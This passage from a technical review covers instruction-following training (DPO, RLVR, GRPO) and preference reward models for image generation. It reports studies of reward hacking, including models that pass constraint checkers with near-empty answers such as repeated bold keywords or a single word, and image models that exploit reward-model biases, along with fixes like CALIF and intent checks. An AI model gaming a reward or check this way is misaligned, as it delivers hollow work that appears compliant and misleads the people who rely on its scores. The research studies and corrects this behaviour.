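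The clarity of a request can matter as well as its length. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o write more specific and complete versions of UltraFeedback requests that had led to poor answers. Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the rewritten data had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.9% when trained on the original data. Mistral 7B gained less, from 13.0% to 14.6%. Training on the original data had also improved both models over their SFT checkpoints. AlpacaEval 2 measures general quality, so these results don't show whether clearer requests improve constraint following.

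Later work suggests that a large number of constraints is not a problem in itself. Mehta and colleagues' requests had several times as many constraints as Kim and colleagues' hardest ones, and training on them still improved results on outside tests. Training depends on a difference in score between a model's better and worse answers. Partial credit provides one even when no answer is perfect, whereas accepting only perfect answers would leave a model almost nothing to learn from in a thirty-clause request. The order of the requests may matter little. In the *LIFT* experiments, Qwen3-32B scored about the same whether it trained on easy tasks before hard ones or on a mix, but this was a weak test because neighboring difficulty levels overlapped so much.

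## Rewards from programs that check constraints

When a program can check every constraint in a request, developers can train a model on the results of those checks instead of on preferences. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is not preference tuning, but it tests the broader suspicion that training on any narrow reward harms whatever the reward leaves out. A constraint checker doesn't measure whether the output answers the request at all, just as preference judgments on short requests don't cover most of what a long specification contains.

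### From verdicts to a reward

For each of the $n$ constraints in a request, a short program reads the output and returns a verdict $v_i$, which is 1 if the output meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the verdicts:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight that the developers choose. If every weight is $1/n$, the reward is the share of constraints met, as in the rubric rewards above, except that programs check the constraints instead of a judge model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 if the output meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

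The model then learns through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same request. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and many versions divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

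Suppose four outputs meet five, four, four and three of a request's five constraints. With partial credit, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so training reinforces the first output and discourages the last. With the all-or-nothing rule, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and training discourages the last three equally.

### Gains on constraints, losses on ordinary requests

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this training to the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. They took prompts from the model's SFT data and added constraints from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

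| Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| DPO, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The gain of 19 points on IFBench is four times DPO's gain, and it came on constraints the model had not trained on. For constraints about individual words, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, more than half of what DPO had added. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, so the harm extended beyond requests with unusual constraints. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by about two points at most.

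Ignoring the constraints, GPT-4.1 also judged how well answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts served the request, and it rated the DPO checkpoint higher on both tests. In an extreme case, a user asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit, in an answer of at least 972 words with certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The model just repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

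Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding a reward model trained on preferences. An answer that earned a constraint reward gained another point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to the DPO checkpoint's 33.5%, and 86.1% on IFEval. But it scored 30.0% on IFBench, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

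*STAIF* uses preference training for soft constraints, such as tone, and verifiable rewards for hard ones, in separate stages. The order of such stages could matter. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that later training on a model's own outputs can reinforce only what the model still produces. If a constraint stage had nearly eliminated full answers, later training of this kind would have few to reinforce.

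### Training on more constraints than the test contains

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the maximum number of constraints per training request from one to six. Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, even though neither test puts more than three constraints in a request.

With DPO, Kim and colleagues found instead that training on requests with four constraints generally worked better than training on requests with six. This may be because every request in their six-constraint set had six, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' requests had anywhere from one to the maximum, so their model still trained on some easy ones. Partial credit for meeting some of the constraints may also have helped that model.

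The model also did worse on IFEval when the numbers in its training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, even when the type of constraint was familiar. For example, the limits might be 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

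A program's checks can also be used to build preference pairs, so Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 31,751 prompts. For DPO, five other models wrote the answers, and each pair contained an answer that met every constraint and an answer that missed at least one.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, from the SFT checkpoint | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| DPO, from the DPO checkpoint | 79.7 | 29.3 |
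| GRPO, from the SFT checkpoint | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| GRPO, from the DPO checkpoint | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored about ten points higher than the other method on IFEval, but only 3.4 and 1.3 points higher on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints. Both methods did better when training started from the DPO checkpoint rather than the SFT checkpoint, so the earlier preference tuning had not made the model harder to train on constraints.

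The comparison is weak evidence about long requests, because it excluded most of them for lacking a perfect answer. Of the requests that the five models completed perfectly, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO doesn't need a perfect answer in advance, so it can also train on the excluded requests.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found the same limit with different requests in *IFDecorator*. They sampled 64 answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 20% of the requests produced both a passing and a failing answer. DPO on the resulting pairs changed the IFEval score from 72.6% to 71.5%, while their version of RLVR raised it to 83.7%. DPO can do better when the rules for pairing are looser. Kim and colleagues allowed chosen answers to miss a constraint and gained almost eight points on IFEval.

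### Olmo 3 from DPO to RLVR

The final stage of Olmo 3's training combined constraint rewards with training on mathematics, code and general chat. A judge model scored the chat answers for quality. Constraint prompts made up 29% of the mix for the Think models and 22% for the Instruct models.

| Model | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, RLVR | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
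| 32B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 7B Think | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Think | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B Think, longer RLVR | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

IFBench scores rose in every row, and AlpacaEval scores fell in all but one. The last row shows the same 32B Think model after about three times as many training steps. The extra steps added 20 points on IFBench and returned the AlpacaEval score to exactly what it was after SFT.

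The training covered several skills, so the constraint rewards may not have caused all of this. Ettinger and colleagues tested them separately on a 7B Think model. When they trained it on IFEval constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Training on the full mix gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high, which they credit to the judge model's reward for chat. That reward evidently did not fully protect the 32B models.

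They also ran RLVR on the 7B Think model with and without the DPO stage, which shows whether the small loss from DPO lasted. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the IFEval score was 82.8% without DPO and 82.3% with it. With one run each, that gap is well within the noise. RLVR appears to have erased any harm from DPO on simple constraints.

### Answers that pass the check but ignore the request

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave models IFBench requests and recorded how often the answers met all the constraints. To measure answer quality directly, they also had judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer served the underlying request.

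Models already in wide use can pass the constraint check with answers that have almost no content. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request by itself, it gave a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts that answer as a success because it meets the constraint, but the judges rated it 2.00. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with the highest constraint scores tended to lose the most quality when a constraint was added.

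That pattern could have many causes, so comparing checkpoints gives better evidence. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints tested, the RLVR model met more constraints than the DPO model it came from but gave worse answers.

They then trained five models on constraint rewards alone. These were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written-out reasoning ("thinking"), and Tülu 3 8B from its DPO checkpoint. The training data had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. On average, the share of IFBench requests with all constraints met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five cases. Answers from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking shrank from 485 tokens to 152, much like the answers that collapsed under a comma ban.

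Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward. A model that ignores an instruction to end each sentence with an emoji may well write a better explanation than one that follows it. Quality fell by 2.05 points for answers that went from failing the check to passing it, and part of that drop may come from meeting the constraints. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on requests where the starting model had already met the constraints, so the training made those answers worse without improving compliance.

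For example, a user asked what a piece of code did and added that no word should appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, reasonable explanation that passed the check. After training, it answered with the single word "config", which also passed.

### Scores on tests with richer requirements

The most relevant evidence on long specifications comes from three tests that programs can't score: AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts for requests with several requirements. FollowBench and ComplexBench include requirements on content and style. The table gives scores before and after training on constraint rewards. The AdvancedIF and FollowBench scores are the rates at which responses meet every constraint, while the ComplexBench scores are for criteria on usefulness and factual accuracy.

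| Model | AdvancedIF, before | AdvancedIF, after | FollowBench, before | FollowBench, after | ComplexBench, before | ComplexBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 | 12.4 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.9 | 23.6 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.0 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
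| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 27.7 | 28.4 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

With thinking turned off, Qwen3-1.7B's AdvancedIF score fell by almost a third, from 18.08% to 12.44%. This is erosion as defined above, and it came from training meant only to improve constraint following. Several of the other differences are too small to mean much, since scores often varied by half a point or more between runs.

The five models did better after training in 14 of 45 comparisons across the nine measures on the three tests. Nine of the 14 gains came from models run with thinking, and six of those nine came from Qwen3-4B. Four of the 14 were on ComplexBench's criteria for format and length, which most resemble the training constraints. All five models got worse on ComplexBench's criteria for word choice, meaning and usefulness.

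Thinking may protect a model by letting it plan an answer that both meets the constraints and covers the request, but Yoon and colleagues did not test this. What the reward covers also matters. When Mehta and colleagues trained a similar 4-billion-parameter model on long expert rubrics, its AdvancedIF score rose by eight points.

### CALIF and what it costs

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term in the reward. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. Bayes' rule gives

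$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \times p(c \mid x, y).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to"; the full rule also divides by a quantity that is the same for every answer. A good answer has to do well on both factors, by being a likely answer to the request alone and by meeting the constraints, but the checking program measures only whether it meets the constraints.

The obvious remedy is to reward likelihood as well, but a model can earn that reward by repeating itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. With a direct bonus for likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

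Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The researchers compute each answer's average log-probability per token, given the request alone. Call these $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. During training, they compute the same figure, $\ell$, for each new answer and set the reward as follows:

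$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the share of constraints met, and the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1. An answer that meets no constraints gets no reward, even if it is inside the range. Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.5, $\ell_1$ is −0.9, and an answer meets three of four constraints. Its reward is 0.85 if its figure is −1.2, and 0.75 if its figure is −5, as it might be for a bare list of keywords. If its figure is −0.5, the answer is suspiciously predictable and gets no reward.

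The training requests had at most five constraints, so each constraint was worth at least 0.2, twice the bonus. The bonus therefore couldn't make up for a missed constraint. It affected the ranking only among answers that met the same number of constraints, which ordinary constraint training rewards equally even if one is full and another is empty.

With CALIF, average quality was 4.59, slightly above the starting 4.51. The share of IFBench requests with all constraints met rose by 7.7 points to 34.64%, compared with a gain of 18 points with the plain reward. The correction therefore removed more than half of the improvement in compliance. Some of the lost improvement probably had little value, since it included answers like "config".

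CALIF also did better on the richer tests, beating the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B's AdvancedIF score went from 18.1% to 19.3% instead of falling, and Tülu 3's rose from 27.7% to 32.9%. Both limits were necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality rating fell to 2.16 without the lower limit, as low as with the plain reward, and to 3.51 without the upper limit.

A simpler correction is to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. When Yoon and colleagues raised that penalty until Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality, the model's IFBench score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% with CALIF. Guo and colleagues also found that this kind of penalty failed to prevent reward hacking. The same kind of penalty is standard in preference tuning, so these results are a reason not to rely on it alone to protect skills that the reward doesn't measure.

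CALIF may be hard to apply to a long brief. It assumes that the request still makes sense without its constraints and that the starting model answers it well. If thirty clauses define most of what a report should contain, the request without them may be little more than "write a report", and a likely answer to that is a poor guide to what the user wants.

### Harder requests

Constraint training can also help most on the hardest requests. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 3,000 requests with one to six constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints met.

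They found that plain GRPO learns poorly when a group's outputs all earn similar rewards. If every output meets two of six constraints, each one has an advantage of zero, even though all of them are poor. Their main correction adds a second signal that doesn't depend on the group:

$$\delta = 2\sqrt{n}\,\big(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Outputs that meet two of six constraints have a $\delta$ of about −0.8, so training still discourages them, while outputs that meet five have a $\delta$ of about +1.6. A second change limits the size of each update and gives violations more weight than successes.

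On a test of 500 new requests, Gemma met every constraint in 18.8% of requests before training, 29.0% after plain GRPO, and 33.4% after GRPO with both changes. Before training, its success rate fell as the number of constraints rose, and was below 10% at four constraints. At five, the rate was about 12% after plain GRPO and about 20% after GRPO with both changes.

Llama improved less, from 20.8% to 24.8% and 25.4%. On FollowBench, plain GRPO slightly lowered Llama's all-constraint rate, from 59.8% to 58.9%. Both models improved mainly on format, punctuation and length, and only a little where a constraint depended on meaning. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues checked that the models kept their general knowledge, but did not rate the quality of the answers. Some of the newly successful answers could therefore be as empty as those Yoon and colleagues found.

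Guo and colleagues guarded against that by adding a judge model that infers what the user wanted and checks whether the answer provides it. An answer gets a reward only if it passes this check and meets every constraint. To measure reward hacking separately, they wrote requests that a model could meet with a shortcut. For example, a model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets can return just the word "title" in brackets. The intent check cut the rate of such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. When they trained with only script-based checks, the rate peaked at 66%.

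They trained four models this way on 3,625 requests, chosen to be hard but possible. The table shows the change in each model's all-constraint rate on FollowBench, in percentage points:

| Constraints in the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +3.3 | −2.9 | +3.4 |
| 2 | −1.7 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| 3 | +1.7 | +10.9 | +1.0 | +5.1 |
| 4 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +2.5 | +6.9 |
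| 5 | +12.3 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +3.8 |

All four models improved on requests with three or more constraints, and the only declines were on requests with one or two. Llama got slightly worse at the simplest requests and much better at those with the most constraints, which is the reverse of the suspected effect of preference tuning.

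## What preference scores for images reward

People also give image models long, detailed prompts, but the prompts in public image preference data are mostly short. People comparing two pictures can prefer the more attractive one even if it leaves out something in the prompt. A reward model trained on such comparisons may therefore learn more about how attractive a picture is than about how well it matches the prompt.

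Most text-to-image models start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by a text encoder, which is a network that turns the prompt into numbers. Developers can tune the generator with a reward model trained on image comparisons, either through GRPO or by calculating how the generator should change to raise the reward model's score and adjusting it directly.

### Who compared which images

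Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the best-known public dataset, *Pick-a-Pic*, through a web app they built for people who wanted to make images. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, so one prompt could produce many comparisons. A later version has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

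Expert annotators made the comparisons in two other common datasets, ImageReward and HPD v2. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced HPD v2, gives these figures:

| Dataset | Who compared the images | Source of the prompts | Prompts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Experts | DiffusionDB | 9,000 | 137,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of the web app | The same users | 38,000 | 584,000 |
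| HPD v2 | Experts | Mostly DiffusionDB, cleaned by ChatGPT | 108,000 | 798,000 |

DiffusionDB contains 1.8 million prompts that people wrote on Discord. *DiffusionDB* (2022) reports that the most common prompt length is around 6 to 12 tokens, and *PromptMap* (2025) puts the mean at 38 tokens, or fewer than 30 words. Most of the language datasets described earlier have mean lengths above 140 tokens. *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes Pick-a-Pic's prompts as short.

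Pick-a-Pic's users also judged the images against an idea in their heads, which the prompt might describe only in part, so some of their preferences can't be inferred from the prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues asked other people to guess the users' choices, those people scored 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8%. PickScore, the reward model trained on the data, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that, compared with the model it was built from, PickScore often favored the better-looking image, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

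### What lies beyond 77 tokens

PickScore and HPSv2, a reward model trained on HPD v2, are modified versions of CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors (lists of numbers). The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end, so the software discards everything in a prompt after the first 75 tokens, or about 55 words.

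Suppose a 150-word prompt ends by asking for a plain white background. Changing "white" to "black" would not change any image's CLIP-based score, so tuning on that score can't teach a model to get the background right. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also can't use the end of the prompt, because its text encoder is CLIP. Some newer generators can, because they use encoders such as T5 that accept longer text. If developers tune one of these with a CLIP-based reward, the reward still doesn't depend on the end of the prompt.

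Liu and colleagues get around the limit by splitting a prompt into sentences, scoring the image against each one and averaging the scores. This didn't work with existing reward models. They tested how often each model, given a long caption, picked the right image out of 5,000. PickScore was right 54.0% of the time when it used only the first 77 tokens, but 31.8% when it averaged over all the sentences. They therefore trained a new reward model, Denscore, on Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, adding long captions written by another model to the original prompts.

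### Two parts of one score

Even if a reward model can read the whole prompt, much of its score may have little to do with it. A CLIP-based model scores an image $y$ for a prompt $p$ by multiplying the image's vector $v_y$ by the prompt's vector $t_p$:

$$s(y,p) = v_y \cdot t_p$$

Liu and colleagues noticed that the vectors of different prompts all point partly in the same direction. They averaged the vectors of many prompts and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a common direction $c$. Each prompt's vector then splits into two parts:

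$$t_p = t_p^{\perp} + \eta c, \qquad \eta = t_p \cdot c$$

The first part is at right angles to $c$ and holds what is particular to the prompt. The number $\eta$ measures how much of the common direction the prompt's vector contains, and it was above 0.6 for both PickScore and Denscore. Putting the two parts into the score gives

$$s(y,p) = v_y \cdot t_p^{\perp} + \eta\,(v_y \cdot c).$$

The first term measures how well the image fits this prompt. In the second, $v_y \cdot c$ depends only on the image. When two images are compared for the same prompt, $\eta$ is the same for both, so the second term is higher for the same image whatever the prompt is.

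Suppose the prompt is "three green apples on a blue plate" and $\eta$ is 0.6. Image A shows exactly that in flat light. Image B is beautifully lit but has only two apples. With made-up values, the scores might be:

| Image | Fit to the prompt | $v_y \cdot c$ | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, three apples | 20 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| B, two apples | 17 | 20 | 12 | 29 |

B wins although it fits the prompt less well.

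To find out what the second term rewards, Liu and colleagues looked at the images that scored lowest and highest on it. Low-scoring images were dull, with large blank areas. With PickScore and Denscore, high-scoring images had rich detail and orderly layouts. With the original CLIP, high-scoring images had nothing obvious in common, so the general tendency to reward detail and order seems to come from preference training.

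Preference training also seems to have weakened the part of the score that depends on the prompt. PickScore is a tuned version of CLIP-H. Using only the first term and the first 77 tokens, CLIP-H picked the right image for 85.8% of the captions and PickScore for 67.6%. The gap was wider for longer captions. With captions cut to one sentence, CLIP-H scored 53.1% and PickScore 42.3%, and with up to eight sentences they scored 84.1% and 63.5%. Part of the wider gap may come from averaging over sentences, which neither model learned to do.

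### Giving the prompt more weight

The second term can dominate tuning even when it's a modest part of each score, because every prompt pushes the generator in the same direction $c$, while the prompt-specific pushes differ and partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues found that the generator then developed similar visual patterns for every prompt.

To fix this, they multiply the second term by a weight $\omega$ during tuning. With $\omega = 0.3$, image A in the example scores 21.8 and B scores 20.6, so the faithful image scores higher. Removing the term ($\omega = 0$) led to poor-looking images. Of the weights they tried, 0.3 worked best, though they warn that the best value varies with the model and the training method.

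They applied the full method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting with SFT on about two million images with detailed captions. In the table below, VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a separate vision-language model (one that takes both images and text). FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | VQAScore | FID |
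|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.57 | 24.96 |
| After SFT | 86.18 | 20.09 |
| After 1,250 steps of reward tuning | 87.11 | 19.63 |
| After 3,750 steps of reward tuning | 87.24 | 24.28 |

Reward tuning made the model more faithful to long prompts than SFT alone, and VQAScore rose at every prompt length tested, from 15 to 500 tokens. Tuning beyond the first 1,250 steps added little to that gain and returned FID almost to its starting value. GPT-4o judged the final model's image the better match for the prompt in 668 of 1,000 comparisons with the original model, and the original's in 195, but that result includes the effect of SFT.

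### When extra detail lowers the score

The preference models in Liu and colleagues' study favored rich detail. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, Ba, Zhang and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that such models score highly detailed images too low. They had a language model expand short prompts, generated images from both versions, and scored both sets against the short prompts. Images from the expanded prompts got a better aesthetic rating (6.78 versus 6.56) but a lower ImageReward score (0.914 versus 0.955).

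They explain this by treating CLIP's score as a measure of shared information:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{P \times Y}}$$

Here $P$ is the information in the prompt, $Y$ is the information in the image, and $S$ is what they share. If a prompt has 4 units of information and the image shows exactly those 4, the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 1$. If the image also has 5 units of detail that aren't in the prompt, the score falls to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.67$, even though the image still shows everything in the prompt.

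The effect is much weaker in some preference models than in CLIP. PickScore's average fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. In 75% of pairs in a separate test on Pick-a-Pic prompts, it scored the image from the expanded prompt above the one a user had preferred. Preference training seems to raise scores for detailed images, which largely offsets CLIP's penalty. Some of the drop may also be justified, since expanding a prompt can change the original request.

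The penalty for extra details should matter less when the prompt is long, because the prompt already includes the details. But if the scorer reads only the first 77 tokens, details requested after that count as extra, so a faithful image could score lower for showing them.

### What happens when a model maximizes the score

Tuning on these scores can make an image model worse at following prompts. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards. They tested it on UniGenBench and two other tests of prompt following. UniGenBench has 600 prompts with one to five requirements each, and a judge model checks each requirement separately.

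| Reward used in tuning | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 49.2 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 6.52 |

Tuning with HPSv2 lowered all three measures of prompt following, which is erosion as defined above. The GenEval score for counting objects fell from 71.6 to 62.8. The aesthetic score rose, as did the scores from PickScore and ImageReward, neither of which was used in the tuning. A developer who checked only the scores that rose would have concluded that the model had improved.

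The pictures eventually got worse too. With HPSv2, the colors became oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160, while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, a newer model that also gives each image a single score, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. This is reward hacking, as with the language models that learned to pass a constraint check with a single word.

Wang and colleagues blame what they call an "illusory advantage", which arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the best one has an advantage of 1.34. It would have the same advantage if the scores were 2, 4, 6 and 8. A trivial difference therefore influences training as much as a large one, and training can amplify small biases in the reward model.

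Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a model to compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best one again has an advantage of 1.34. However, win rates limit the influence of outliers. If the top score in the first group were 0.300 instead of 0.283, that image's advantage would be 1.73 with scores but still 1.34 with win rates. This limit may matter if an unusually high score comes from exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

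Another experiment made the two changes one at a time. When Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, the dark style largely went away, and the UniGenBench score rose from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing UnifiedReward with the model that compares images directly raised the score to 69.5. Win rates therefore improved the images' look, but most of the gain in prompt following came from using a better model to compare them.

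Ba and colleagues tuned a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and also got mixed results. Tuning on PickScore lowered its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.66, mainly because it made more mistakes with color. Tuning on HPSv2 left the score at 0.69, and tuning on ImageReward raised it to 0.70.

Human raters often prefer the tuned models. Ten annotators compared images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with images from a version tuned on one of Ba and colleagues' reward models. They preferred the tuned model 71% of the time, judging how well each image expressed the prompt and how appealing it was together. That reward model doesn't read the prompt, yet the tuned model's images also scored slightly higher on CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt (0.342 against 0.340). A reward for appearance doesn't have to make a model less faithful to the prompt, but a single rating for both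 qualities can't show how much each contributed to the annotators' preference.

### Reward models that can read the whole prompt

Newer reward models start from large vision-language models, which can take in much longer prompts than CLIP, but their training data may still consist mostly of short prompts. *HPSv3* (2025), for example, kept 103,700 prompts from HPD v2 and added images and choices from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

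Preference training can also damage the underlying model's ability to check an image against a description. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models score a correct description of an image above an incorrect one. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 89.4% of the time and the preference-trained HPSv3 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. HPSv3 was better at predicting which of two images people preferred, at 66.8% against 56.6%. The paper treats Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 was built from, but *HPSv3++* (2026) names the older Qwen2-VL, so the comparison may not show exactly what training changed.

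They avoided that uncertainty by training a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, themselves. It also became worse at checking descriptions during preference training. Updating fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the tuned weights with the original ones didn't help.

Changing the data worked better. Su and colleagues added training pairs with one image and two descriptions, only one of which is correct. Any part of the score that depends only on the image is the same for both descriptions and cancels out, so the model has to use the text to rank them correctly. These pairs made up about 24% of the data, and the rest were ordinary comparisons. The resulting reward model was much better at checking descriptions against images than other preference-trained models, and it predicted human preferences about as well as HPSv3.

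The difference also appeared in generated images. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, a generator tuned with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. When each reward model chose the best of 50 images from SD-Turbo, the new reward model's choices scored 64.5% on GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next best.

Another way to separate looks from faithfulness to the prompt is to ask annotators about each one separately. *HPSv3++* collected about 95,000 comparisons this way on how well images followed the prompt and 117,000 on aesthetics. On held-out comparisons of prompt following, its model agreed with the annotators 88.1% of the time, against 73.3% for HPSv3. The gain was much smaller on MJ-Bench, an outside test, where accuracy on prompt following rose only from 69.0% to 69.8%. Both models were at least 97% accurate on image quality in that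 test, so even these recent reward models are much better at spotting a bad-looking image than one that doesn't match its prompt.

These averages don't show how accurate the models are on long prompts. No 2026 reward model appears to have a published score on long prompts alone, so it remains unclear whether a model that can read a 200-word prompt can also judge an image against all of it.

Some developers no longer use preference labels for this purpose. *PromptEcho* (2026) takes its reward directly from a vision-language model. On detailed captions like those used in training, a judge model rated the tuned version of the generator Z-Image better at following the prompt in 61.5% of comparisons, and the original better in 34.7%. *CapRL++* (2026) turns each prompt into multiple-choice questions and rewards an image by how many a vision-language model answers correctly from the image alone.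 With one question per requirement, a detail at the end of a long prompt would count as much as one at the beginning.

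## Image models tested on short and long versions of a prompt

If reward tuning makes an image model miss parts of the prompt, the damage should be greatest on prompts with many requirements. To test this, one can score the same model on short and long prompts before and after tuning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such scores for the image generator FLUX.1-dev in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*. They tuned the model with two methods, using a public set of mostly short prompts. Both methods lowered its score on long prompts. On short prompts, one method barely changed the score and the other raised it.

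### How the two forms of a prompt differ

The scores come from a test that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *UniGenBench++*. It adds a long version of each prompt to UniGenBench, the 600-prompt test from their Pref-GRPO experiments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each short prompt to include a randomly chosen theme and type of subject, along with one to five test points. A test point is a single requirement, such as a material, a gesture or a negation. Gemini then expanded the short prompt into a long one, keeping the main subjects and their key attributes but adding detail about appearance, scene and background. It also revised the list of test points, dropping any that no longer applied and adding up to five.

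For example, the short prompt might be "a wooden robot hugging a smaller metal robot", with test points for material, size and contact. The long version might add rust, a lantern and a foggy street, with test points for some of those too.

Gemini also judges each image, one test point at a time. The overall score is the average of ten category scores, so it is a kind of per-constraint rate.

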